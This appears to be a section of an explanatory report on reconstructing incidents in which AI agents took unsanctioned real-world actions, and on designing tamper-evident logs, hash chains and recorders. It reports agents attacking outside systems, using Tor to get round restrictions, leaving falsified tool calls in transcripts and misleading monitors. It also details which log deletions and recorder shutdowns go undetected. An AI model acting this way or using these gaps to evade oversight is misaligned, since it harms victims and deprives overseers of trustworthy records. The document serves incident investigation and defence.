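The scale needs no numbers, and to use it, investigators must consider whether anyone could have altered a record and whether other records agree with it. The helpdesk company's backup log is C2 if the agent could edit it. The provider's bill ranks higher, although it shows little about what the agent did. Casey's "possible" means something different from the verdict "possible", so investigators who use both need to define each.

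A likelihood ratio compares how likely the evidence is under two explanations. The helpdesk investigators might write, "The file's appearance during the gap is about six times as likely if the agent copied and published the records as if an outsider did both." They should not write that the agent is six times as likely to be responsible.

A 2015 guideline from the European Network of Forensic Science Institutes describes these ratios in words. A ratio between 2 and 10 is "weak support", one between 10 and 100 is "moderate support", and one above a million is "extremely strong support". The file's timing is therefore weak support for the agent explanation. If the agent had also failed the website's bot check 300 times in tests, that result would favor the outsider explanation by about ten to one. Combined, the ratios give 6 ÷ 10, or 0.6, which slightly favors the outsider explanation. Casey's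 scale could give both pieces of evidence the same grade without showing that they support opposite explanations.

The figure of six in this example is based partly on a guess. Investigators can grade every record on a scale like Casey's and give a ratio only where they can explain its numbers.

### When "no evidence" counts as evidence

The helpdesk agent could have found a key to the company's bulk mailing service and used it to email customers. A statement that the investigators found no evidence of such emails is worthless unless they obtained the mailing service's log. Even then, its value depends on whether the log would have shown the emails and whether the investigators would have noticed them.

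To measure how often a scan of many transcripts misses incidents, investigators can write invented incidents into copies of real transcripts, mix these with the rest, and count how many the scan finds. If it finds 46 of 50, its estimated detection rate is 92%, with a 95% interval of about 81% to 97%. The scan may therefore miss about 3% to 19% of similar incidents.

If the scan then finds four real incidents, the expected number it missed is between about 0.1 and 0.9. If it finds none, and investigators had put the chance of one incident at 50%, that chance falls to about 7% at a detection rate of 92%, or 16% at a rate of 81%.

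These figures apply only to incidents that resemble the planted ones. People plant the kinds of incidents they can already imagine, and usually make them short and complete. A real incident may stretch over millions of tokens or several agents' transcripts, none of which looks alarming alone. A container reset may have erased the decisive part. The agent's reasoning may also mislead the AI model doing the scan into finding nothing wrong.

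METR's first scan for deception missed an unfamiliar kind of incident, falsified tool calls that agents had left in their transcripts. METR found them through follow-up work and then ran a separate scan for transcript tampering, which led to the 96 cases. Before the follow-up work, METR could have accurately reported that it had scanned for deception and found no falsified tool calls, but this would have misled readers into thinking the transcripts contained none.

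Scans also produce false alarms. When METR searched for agents that had considered alerting humans, it got 10 hits, of which three to six were real. Investigators should therefore report how many hits they checked by hand and publish a separate detection rate for each kind of planted incident.

### Anthropic's two searches

Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 evaluation runs in which, the company said, Claude could have obtained internet access. It began the search on July 23, identified three incidents the next day and published them on July 30. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, it found another set of runs with internet access, which contained a fourth incident.

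The first search had relied on AI agents to find the relevant transcripts, and the agents missed this set. Testing how well the scan read the 141,006 runs could not have exposed the mistake, because the missing runs were not among them. Because of the omission, the July post also gave April as the date of the earliest incidents, when the fourth incident dated to January.

For the second search, Anthropic gathered about 481 million transcripts, including training runs, many evaluations unrelated to hacking, and logs of subagents. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, that this stage flagged. The search found the four known incidents again and "no other cases of similar or worse severity".

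The result is good evidence that no other incident in those transcripts looked much like the four, but weaker evidence about unfamiliar kinds of incident. Finding all four known cases is a small test, since a scan that detects only 47% of incidents would find all four one time in 20. The people who built the scan also already knew about these cases, and all four came from exercises built by the same partner.

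Both stages have to work for the search to find an incident. If the first stage forwards 95% of incidents and the second flags 90% of those, the search finds 85.5%. The first stage could miss an agent that started a script if the agent's transcript contained no network address, even if the script later attacked an outside system. In the second stage, Claude might accept another Claude model's claim that its target was simulated, as one of Anthropic's monitors did with Mythos 5.

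Reading a random sample of the discarded transcripts would not fill this gap. If investigators read 3,000 of the roughly 472 million and found nothing, the share containing an incident could still be as high as 0.1%, or about 472,000 transcripts. Planted incidents are more useful because they test the first stage directly.

The phrase "similar or worse severity" also allows for lesser incidents. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described cases where Claude ran commands on a server through a basic flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considered these cases significantly less severe, so they don't contradict its September finding, though a reader who took that finding to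 mean nothing else had happened would have been wrong.

An earlier post, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), stated the limits of a negative finding more clearly. In recent evaluations run inside its own sandbox software, the company found no case of a model breaking through the sandbox's boundary to reach outside resources. It added that models had used various misconfigurations, but none of these led to a compromise outside the sandbox. The post also acknowledged that before July, Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts afterwards. The lack of earlier reports was therefore weak evidence that no earlier incidents had occurred.

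### Findings with denominators

A count of incidents means little without the number of runs in which they could have occurred. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, gives both. The institute ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 of those runs.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
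|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| The other five models together | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The rate per run was 21% for Mythos 5 and 3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Dividing 19 actions by 122 runs would give a meaningless rate, because most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort by a single agent. Even the runs were not fully independent, because one agent left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them. A standard confidence interval would therefore be too narrow. The zero for the other five models is also limited evidence, since 44 clean runs are compatible with a true rate of up to 6.6%.

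The unsanctioned activity began on July 25. AISI noticed it on July 28, when its security team saw data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. The agent had used Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub, a site where developers share code. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran, so an agent that did the same things over an ordinary connection might have gone unnoticed for longer.

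AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. It then reviewed the full set with automated scans and expert readers, so its count of 19 actions does not depend on the Tor alert alone. The investigation found no real-world harm from the actions, although some had a limited effect. AISI could not say how likely such behavior was in other settings, or exactly when the agent understood that its actions were real. It was still auditing past evaluations for similar behavior, so the count covers only this exercise.

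### Who investigates, and with what access

AISI and Anthropic were investigating their own tests. Aviation has rules against self-investigation. Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, issued by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), requires each country to have an accident investigation authority that is independent of its aviation regulator and of anyone else who could interfere. The authority investigates only to prevent further accidents. It does not assign blame or liability, which courts handle in separate proceedings, so witnesses have less reason to hide mistakes.

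The standard format for a final report puts factual information, analysis, conclusions and safety recommendations in separate parts, in that order. A reader who rejects the analysis can then still use the facts. This separation matters for reports on agents too. The account in Anthropic's July post of what the three models did largely held up, but within six weeks the company withdrew its explanation that the models sincerely believed they were in a simulation.

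The inquiry by METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI worked under different rules:

| | ICAO Annex 13 | The inquiry at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The authority decides | OpenAI set the dates, and the two sides agreed on seven questions |
| Evidence | Unhampered access to the wreckage and all relevant material | Data that OpenAI supplied, without direct access to its systems |
| Changes to the report | Countries involved can comment on the draft, and the authority amends it or appends their comments if they wish | OpenAI could redact anything that was not public |
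| Time | A preliminary report within 30 days and a final one within a year if possible | Six days on site, with publication 28 days after the agreement |

The agreed questions left out how the behavior had arisen in training, whether it was part of a broader pattern, and how well OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation had worked. METR initially received about 80 transcripts. It received more during its first two-day visit, but didn't get the full copy of the message board until late on the last day.

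METR then tested how complete its data was. During the second visit, it took 15 random messages about the Hugging Face attack and could trace only three to its 285 or so transcripts. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages, traced 25% of them, and estimated the true share at roughly 30%. It then invited METR back and supplied the larger set.

With that set, METR traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that wrote them, and six more to an agent or its script. It could not trace the last one. METR concluded that its transcripts covered the agents responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity. A result of 99 out of 100 supports a figure of about 95% or more. But both the larger set and the test could miss an agent that communicated only outside the board, because OpenAI had selected the set by searching for the board's address and METR drew its test messages from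 the same board.

OpenAI also limited the published report to 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, although METR's private version had more than 100. METR paraphrased some of the rest. METR stated that, except where noted, OpenAI had redacted nothing else important to the report's conclusions.

Critics argued that an inquiry should not be called independent if the company sets the dates, chooses the data and can redact the report. They added that investigators who depend on a company's goodwill for future access have a reason to be lenient. METR acknowledged that worries about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators had influenced its judgment calls during drafting and redaction, but said it stood by its conclusions. It took no payment, though it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

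In the inquiry's defense, OpenAI twice invited the investigators back after they reported gaps in their data, and without the inquiry the public would have had only the company's own account. The report also includes findings that embarrass OpenAI. The critics' objections therefore give more reason to doubt that the report is complete than to doubt its positive findings. Control over dates, data and redactions can easily keep something out of a report, so a problem's absence from this one is poor evidence that there was none.

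Access terms have varied since then. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could veto publication of their review or redact any part of it, and that it made no redactions. In November, METR reported in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know where its conclusions rest on material they cannot check.

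The agreement for METR's inquiry into the four Claude incidents runs for eight weeks and can be extended. It covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allows employees to share confidential information. This access is much closer to what an aviation investigator would expect, although the company still grants it voluntarily.

### Reporting before the investigation is finished

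The law may require a report long before such an inquiry ends. California gives large AI developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and starting January 1, 2027, New York will give them 72 hours. The incidents of July 2026 may or may not meet either law's definition, but their dates show what an early report can contain.

OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face attack on July 20. A report due 72 hours later would probably have described the second model as a pre-release model, as the company did in its public statement on July 21. OpenAI had corrected that description by August 4, day 15. But METR still said in its first draft, submitted on August 1, that its investigators could not draw confident conclusions. The transcripts they had by then covered only about 30% of the relevant activity.

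Early reports are still useful because victims need to replace stolen passwords before anyone understands an agent's motives. Investigators can limit these reports to claims that later evidence is unlikely to overturn. "At least three incidents" would still have been true after a fourth was found. "The earliest incident found so far dates to April" would have been accurate in July, and readers would have known that the date might change.

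A provisional report should also state when the investigators stopped adding evidence, which records they had not yet obtained or read, and when they expect to publish an update. Anthropic marked its whole July post as its "current understanding" and promised to update it if details changed. Readers can't tell from a general notice like that which statements are weakly supported. The warning would have been more useful on the explanation of what the models believed, which no experiment had yet tested, than on the list of systems they had entered.

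When a finding changes, the investigators should keep the old version available and say what changed and why. In the helpdesk case, a first report might read: "As of noon, we have established that customer records were online by 02:32. We do not know who copied them. We have not yet obtained the database's login records or the website's upload log." If the login records later show that the agent's session read the customer records, the second version can change the agent's involvement from possible to established and cite the login records as the reason.

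## Designing records that make the next reconstruction possible

The helpdesk investigators could not tell who had used the database password, because nothing recorded it. A company can avoid most such problems cheaply if it decides what to record before an incident. The table lists six design choices, starting with the most valuable to a later investigator.

| Design choice | What it would have shown in the helpdesk case | How it can fail |
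|---|---|---|
| Capture outside the agent's reach | Which programs were running and connecting during the gap | The agent takes over the system that does the recording |
| One record per action, even inside scripts | How many customer records a script copied | One fault loses all of a script's records |
| A separate identity for each agent run | Whether the agent or the backup job logged in | The agent uses someone else's credential |
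| Counters that expose gaps | Whether entries disappeared after the harness wrote them | Some actions bypass the counter |
| Snapshots of the end state | Which records changed, and roughly when | Someone reverses a change between snapshots |
| Saved versions of the model, prompt and permissions | Whether the backup account was read-only at 02:31, and which model to re-run | Someone changes a setting without saving a new version |

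Outside capture and per-action records come first because without them there may be no trustworthy evidence of an action. The other choices help investigators attribute actions, find gaps and test their conclusions.

### Recording what programs do

A harness logs the commands it passes on, but not everything those commands do. Any program they start must go through the operating system to open a file or make a connection, so a recorder there can capture much more. Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) built one in *AgentSight* with eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small monitoring programs inside the kernel, the core of the operating system.

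AgentSight reads the agent's traffic with the model before encryption and after decryption. It also logs file operations, network connections and program launches by the agent and every program descended from it. It links these events to a model response by process ancestry, timing (within 100 to 500 milliseconds) and matching text such as file names. In one test, a hidden instruction on a web page made a coding agent send out a system file, and AgentSight captured the whole sequence. The tool slowed three Claude Code tasks by an average of 2.9%.

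These links break if an agent schedules a job for later, because the system's scheduler starts the job long after the model's response. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by labelling each exchange with the model and passing the label to the files, programs and connections the exchange affects. In one test, an agent wrote a malicious script and scheduled it to run every hour. When the scheduler ran the script, the label still led back to the original request. In a second test, the label connected a poisoned instruction file written in one session to a command run in another.

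AgentLoupe slowed three tasks by 8% or less. But the researchers tested it on only two staged attacks and have not measured how often it makes a false link or misses a real one.

An agent with administrator rights on the machine could stop either recorder, so Zheng and colleagues go too far when they call their recording points tamper-proof. If the recorder sends each entry to another system immediately, investigators still have everything it recorded before the agent stopped it. Neither tool would have captured what the OpenAI agents' programs did on Hugging Face's servers. A single database connection can carry thousands of queries that only the database can log separately. Companies therefore also need logs from the systems that receive an agent's requests.

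### Identities, counters and saved versions

If each run had its own short-lived credential, instead of a shared login like the one OpenAI's agents used for the package store, investigators could identify the run from other systems' logs without relying on the harness.

A name in a log field is weaker evidence than a cryptographic signature, which is harder to fake. The program that writes the log may copy whatever name it receives. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets common formats for telemetry, defines fields for an agent's ID, version and conversation in its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its outgoing web requests so that a website can check where they came from. A missing signature proves little, since an agent that has got online through someone else's machine won't sign its requests.

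A counter can expose entries lost in a crash only if it numbers each action before the action happens and keeps its value when the harness restarts. An entry written every minute, even when the agent is idle, would also show when the harness stopped.

Nian and colleagues suggest marking the start and end of each phase of a run, such as a retry or an approval. Without these markers, nobody can tell whether a phase didn't happen or just wasn't recorded. They also show that one missing field can make a rule impossible to check. For example, if the log doesn't record approvals, an auditor can't determine whether a person approved an email, no matter how many other events it contains.

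The record in Tallam's design includes who delegated authority to the agent and which rules the system applied to each action, so investigators would not have to work out permissions later from the settings history. Prompts and tool descriptions rarely change, so the harness can store each version once and put only its hash in each record. Tallam's design also saves a checkpoint before an action takes effect, mainly so that the company can undo the action, but investigators could also use the checkpoint as a snapshot.

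### Making changes to the log visible

In a hash chain, each entry contains the hash of the one before:

*hash of entry n = H(content of entry n, hash of entry n − 1)*

H is a standard hash function, such as SHA-256. Suppose the helpdesk log had contained these three entries. The hashes are invented, and real ones are much longer.

| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Its own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
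| 1 | 02:12, read the configuration file | 000 | 7c1 |
| 2 | 02:19, queried the customer table | 7c1 | e40 |
| 3 | 02:24, wrote an export file | e40 | 92b |

If someone changes entry 2 to "answered a ticket", its hash changes too, perhaps to 5d8. Entry 3 still contains e40, so the mismatch reveals the edit. Deleting entry 2 also causes a mismatch, but deleting entry 3, the last one, leaves a valid chain of two entries. An intruder who can rewrite the whole file can also edit entry 2 and recompute every later hash.

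Signing each entry prevents that rewrite unless the intruder has the signing key. Sending the latest hash to an outside party adds further protection, and that party does not need to see the log. If the outside party holds hash 92b but the chain ends at e40, the log has lost an entry. If the outside party receives a new hash every minute, an intruder can still remove up to a minute of recent entries unnoticed.

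| Change | Hash chain | Signed hash chain | Signed chain, latest hash held outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone edits one entry | Detected | Detected | Detected |
| Someone deletes an entry from the middle | Detected | Detected | Detected |
| Someone deletes the last entries | Missed | Missed | Detected, up to the last hash sent |
| Someone rewrites the whole chain | Missed | Detected, unless they have the key | Detected, up to the last hash sent |
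| The logging program never wrote the entry | Missed | Missed | Missed |

The last row matters most for the helpdesk gap. If the harness had crashed before it wrote entry 2, entry 3 would have contained 7c1, the hash of entry 1. The chain would be unbroken, and the outside party's hash would match it. Only a counter or another log could show that an entry was missing.

A *Merkle tree* makes single entries easier to check. The logging program hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash, the root, is left. For a log with entries A, B, C and D, a company can prove that C was included without revealing the other entries by supplying C, the hash of D and the combined hash of A and B. The investigator recomputes the root and compares it with a copy held outside the company. For a log of a million entries, the proof needs only 20 hashes. Like the chain,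 the tree contains only what the program wrote.

Tallam tested a hash chain in 2,000 trials, each deleting one random log entry. The chain alone detected 88.2% of the deletions, and adding a separate record of its latest hash raised this to 100%. The chain alone missed only deletions of the last entry, so its detection rate depends on the length of the log. The 11.8% miss rate suggests that the test logs had about eight or nine entries. In a log of 1,000 entries, the chain alone would detect 99.9% of random deletions, but it would still not detect an intruder who deleted the last entry to hide the latest action.

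*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) reports the same weakness in a signed chain, where a short test detected edits and forged signatures but not deletions from the end. Nian and colleagues grade logs as 0 (no protection), 1 (append-only), 2 (hash-chained) or 3 (signed). The scale has no level for a copy of the latest hash kept outside the log, so a log with the top grade could still lose its final entries without anyone noticing.

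### What the published designs have been shown to do

Nian and colleagues use Aegis to argue that logging can have acceptable overhead. Aegis checks each tool call before the call runs and writes a signed, hash-chained record. *Proof of Execution* (2026) describes a prototype that also saves the inputs needed to replay an action. *Governed MCP* (2026) describes a system that runs its checks in the kernel.

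| Design | What each record contains | Measured time | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis | Tool, arguments, output, time and decision | 8.3 ms per call (median) | 1,000 calls in a row |
| Tallam | Delegated authority, decision, rules applied and whether the controls worked | 5–15 microseconds per decision (mean) | Simulated agent and company systems |
| *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* | Identity, model, time, tool and a hash of the arguments | 174 microseconds per request (mean) | 5,000 runs on one laptop |
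| *Proof of Execution* | Events, with inputs stored separately | 2.7 ms per execution | Prototype on one machine |
| *Governed MCP* | Time, agent, tool, hash of the arguments and decision | 0.73 microseconds per log entry | Timing of the logging step |
| OpenTelemetry | Agent, model, conversation and token counts, with text optional | Depends on the software | None, as it is a naming standard |

The times are not directly comparable because Aegis's figure includes a network round trip, while Governed MCP's covers only the log entry. But a model call usually takes seconds, so the added time is a poor reason not to keep records. The relative overhead can still be high for very short tasks. Proof of Execution added 66% to its smallest workload and 4% to a busy one.

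In separate tests, Aegis blocked all 48 attacks its developers had selected and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. Those results measure prevention, not whether Aegis recorded everything an agent did. Its records usually identify the program that made a call but not everyone who delegated the task. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that they have not fully audited a deployed system.

OpenTelemetry's conventions are designed for ordinary monitoring, and their defaults are poorly suited to investigations. Recording the agent's messages, system prompt and tool definitions is optional. Software may shorten the messages, and monitoring systems often keep only a sample of operations. The conventions provide no protection against tampering. They moved to a separate repository in June and had no official release as of August 21 (Wang, 2026, *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*). A company can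 use the field names now, but it should turn on recording of the text it needs and turn off sampling.

The most important missing test would measure what share of an agent's actions leave a record when something breaks. *Mandato* (2026) proposes such a test for its own design. The test would restart the logging program, shut down the service that approves actions, and compare the log with the calls that other systems received, counting any call without a record as a defect. It is still a plan, and it would be more demanding if it also included scripts and routes that bypass the logging program.

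### Flight recorders as a model

Regulators require large airliners to carry one recorder for flight data and another for cockpit sound. US rules list 88 measurements that newer airliners must record, including altitude, airspeed and the position of the controls. The recorders' memory must survive an impact of 3,400 times the force of gravity and an hour in a fire at 1,100°C. Investigators could still read Air France 447's recorders after almost two years on the seabed.

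Mandatory recording would make sense for agents that can cause serious harm. The equivalent of survivability is storage that the agent cannot reach, preferably run by another company. A short list of required fields, such as the time, run, model version, tool, credential, destination and result, would help investigators compare records from different systems. Governed MCP already uses a fixed set of fields, but it records only a hash of each command's arguments. An investigator could use the hash to confirm a suspected command but could not read an unknown one.

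Flight recorders also show the danger of keeping records too briefly. MH370's voice recorder kept only the last two hours, so even if searchers find it, the conversation from when the plane turned back will probably be gone. Governed MCP stores its records in a ring buffer, which overwrites the oldest entries when it is full. An agent that makes thousands of harmless calls could push out important records unless the system copies them elsewhere first.

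The comparison fails in other ways. A data recorder that saves 1,024 twelve-bit values a second produces about 138 MB in 25 hours, and engineers know what each value means. A large group of agents can produce far more, much of it free text that people have no time to read. An aircraft also carries its own recorders, while an agent's actions may be spread over logs at its developer, a cloud provider and several victims.

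People on board an aircraft can disable its recorders. In the 1997 crash of SilkAir flight 185, both recorders stopped minutes before impact, and investigators disagreed about why. Such gaps could be more common with AI agents, because an agent, unlike an aircraft, might disable its own recording. Whoever runs the storage should therefore get an alert when records stop arriving.

Aviation offers a useful precedent on privacy. US law bars the accident investigation board from publishing cockpit voice recordings, although it can release relevant parts of a transcript. Companies might keep fuller agent transcripts if they knew that only investigators could read them.

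### How much storage this takes

Suppose the helpdesk agent works for eight hours a night, during which it makes 2,000 model calls and its scripts perform 10,000 actions. Each of these 12,000 events needs a 1 KB record, and each model call adds 6 KB of new text.

| What the company saves | Calculation | Per night | Over 183 nights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event records | 12,000 × 1 KB | 12 MB | 2.2 GB |
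| New text, stored once | 2,000 × 6 KB | 12 MB | 2.2 GB |
| The full input of every call, at 400 KB each | 2,000 × 400 KB | 800 MB | 146 GB |
| Hourly copies of the whole database | 8 × 400 MB | 3.2 GB | 586 GB |
| Hourly copies of changed records, if 1% change | 8 × 4 MB | 32 MB | 5.9 GB |

Storing six months of event records, new text and changed records would cost about 21 cents a month, assuming a price of 2 cents per GB a month. Even storing the full inputs and full database copies would cost only about $15 a month.

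Most of each input repeats earlier text. The harness can store each piece of text once and, for each call, save a list of the pieces it sent, so investigators can rebuild the exact input. For 10,000 agents like this one, this would reduce the six-month total from about 1.5 million GB to 22,000 GB, and the monthly bill from $29,000 to $440. The full inputs here take up 67 times as much space as the event records. Proof of Execution estimates that captured inputs can add 10 to 100 times the size of the event log.

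### Personal data and passwords in the log

Privacy is a harder problem than storage. A helpdesk transcript contains customers' names, complaints and account details, so a complete archive would be almost as sensitive as the database. OpenTelemetry warns that agents' messages are likely to contain personal information. Nian and colleagues say that full records can conflict with privacy rules that limit data collection, but they leave open how to resolve the conflict.

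The company can keep the text outside the hash chain and put only its hash in the chain, so that it can delete a customer's text without breaking the chain. Anyone who has the hash of something short, such as a phone number, can easily work out the original by trying every possibility, so the company should add a random value to the text before hashing it, and delete that value along with the text. If it removes old entries completely, it needs to keep enough hashes to verify the rest, or accept that nobody can check the log before a certain date.

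Passwords and keys need different treatment because anyone who reads them in a log can use them. The logging program can replace each one with a hash that is the same every time the credential appears. For a long random key, two companies could compare plain hashes, much as OpenAI and Hugging Face compared stolen credentials, without revealing the key. This isn't safe for passwords that people choose, because they are too easy to guess. The program may also miss credentials that an agent has encoded or split up, so companies should still restrict access to the log.

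### How long to keep records, and what the law requires

A company could keep its small event records for a year or more and delete the full text sooner, unless an incident requires it to pause deletion. Six months may be too short even for the event records. Anthropic didn't find its January 2026 incident until August, by which time the transcript would have been deleted under a six-month limit.

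The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically throughout their life, and both providers and the companies using the systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months. According to the National Law Review, an amendment postponing these duties took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before they would have started for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, credit and law enforcement. The duties now start on December 2, 2027 for those systems and, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026), on August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

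Even then, the logging duties will not cover many agents. An agent that answers ordinary support tickets probably does not count as high-risk. The Act also exempts most research and testing before a system goes on the market, which is where the Hugging Face attack and Anthropic's four incidents began.

US state rules on records are narrower still. California's law on frontier AI requires a developer that redacts a published safety document to keep the unredacted information for five years. The state's employment rules require employers to keep data from automated decision systems for four years. Neither requires companies to log an agent's tool calls.

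Until the law is more specific, the companies involved have to divide the work themselves. An agent's developer is in the best position to record inputs, tool calls, results and the plans the agent rejected, because others may not be able to add those records later. The company using the agent can protect the logs, set alerts and adapt both to the agent's job. When agents from several companies work together, whoever runs the software that coordinates them should keep the identifiers consistent. Users should get a readable list of what the agent did, since they may notice a wrong payment or email before a monitoring system flags it.
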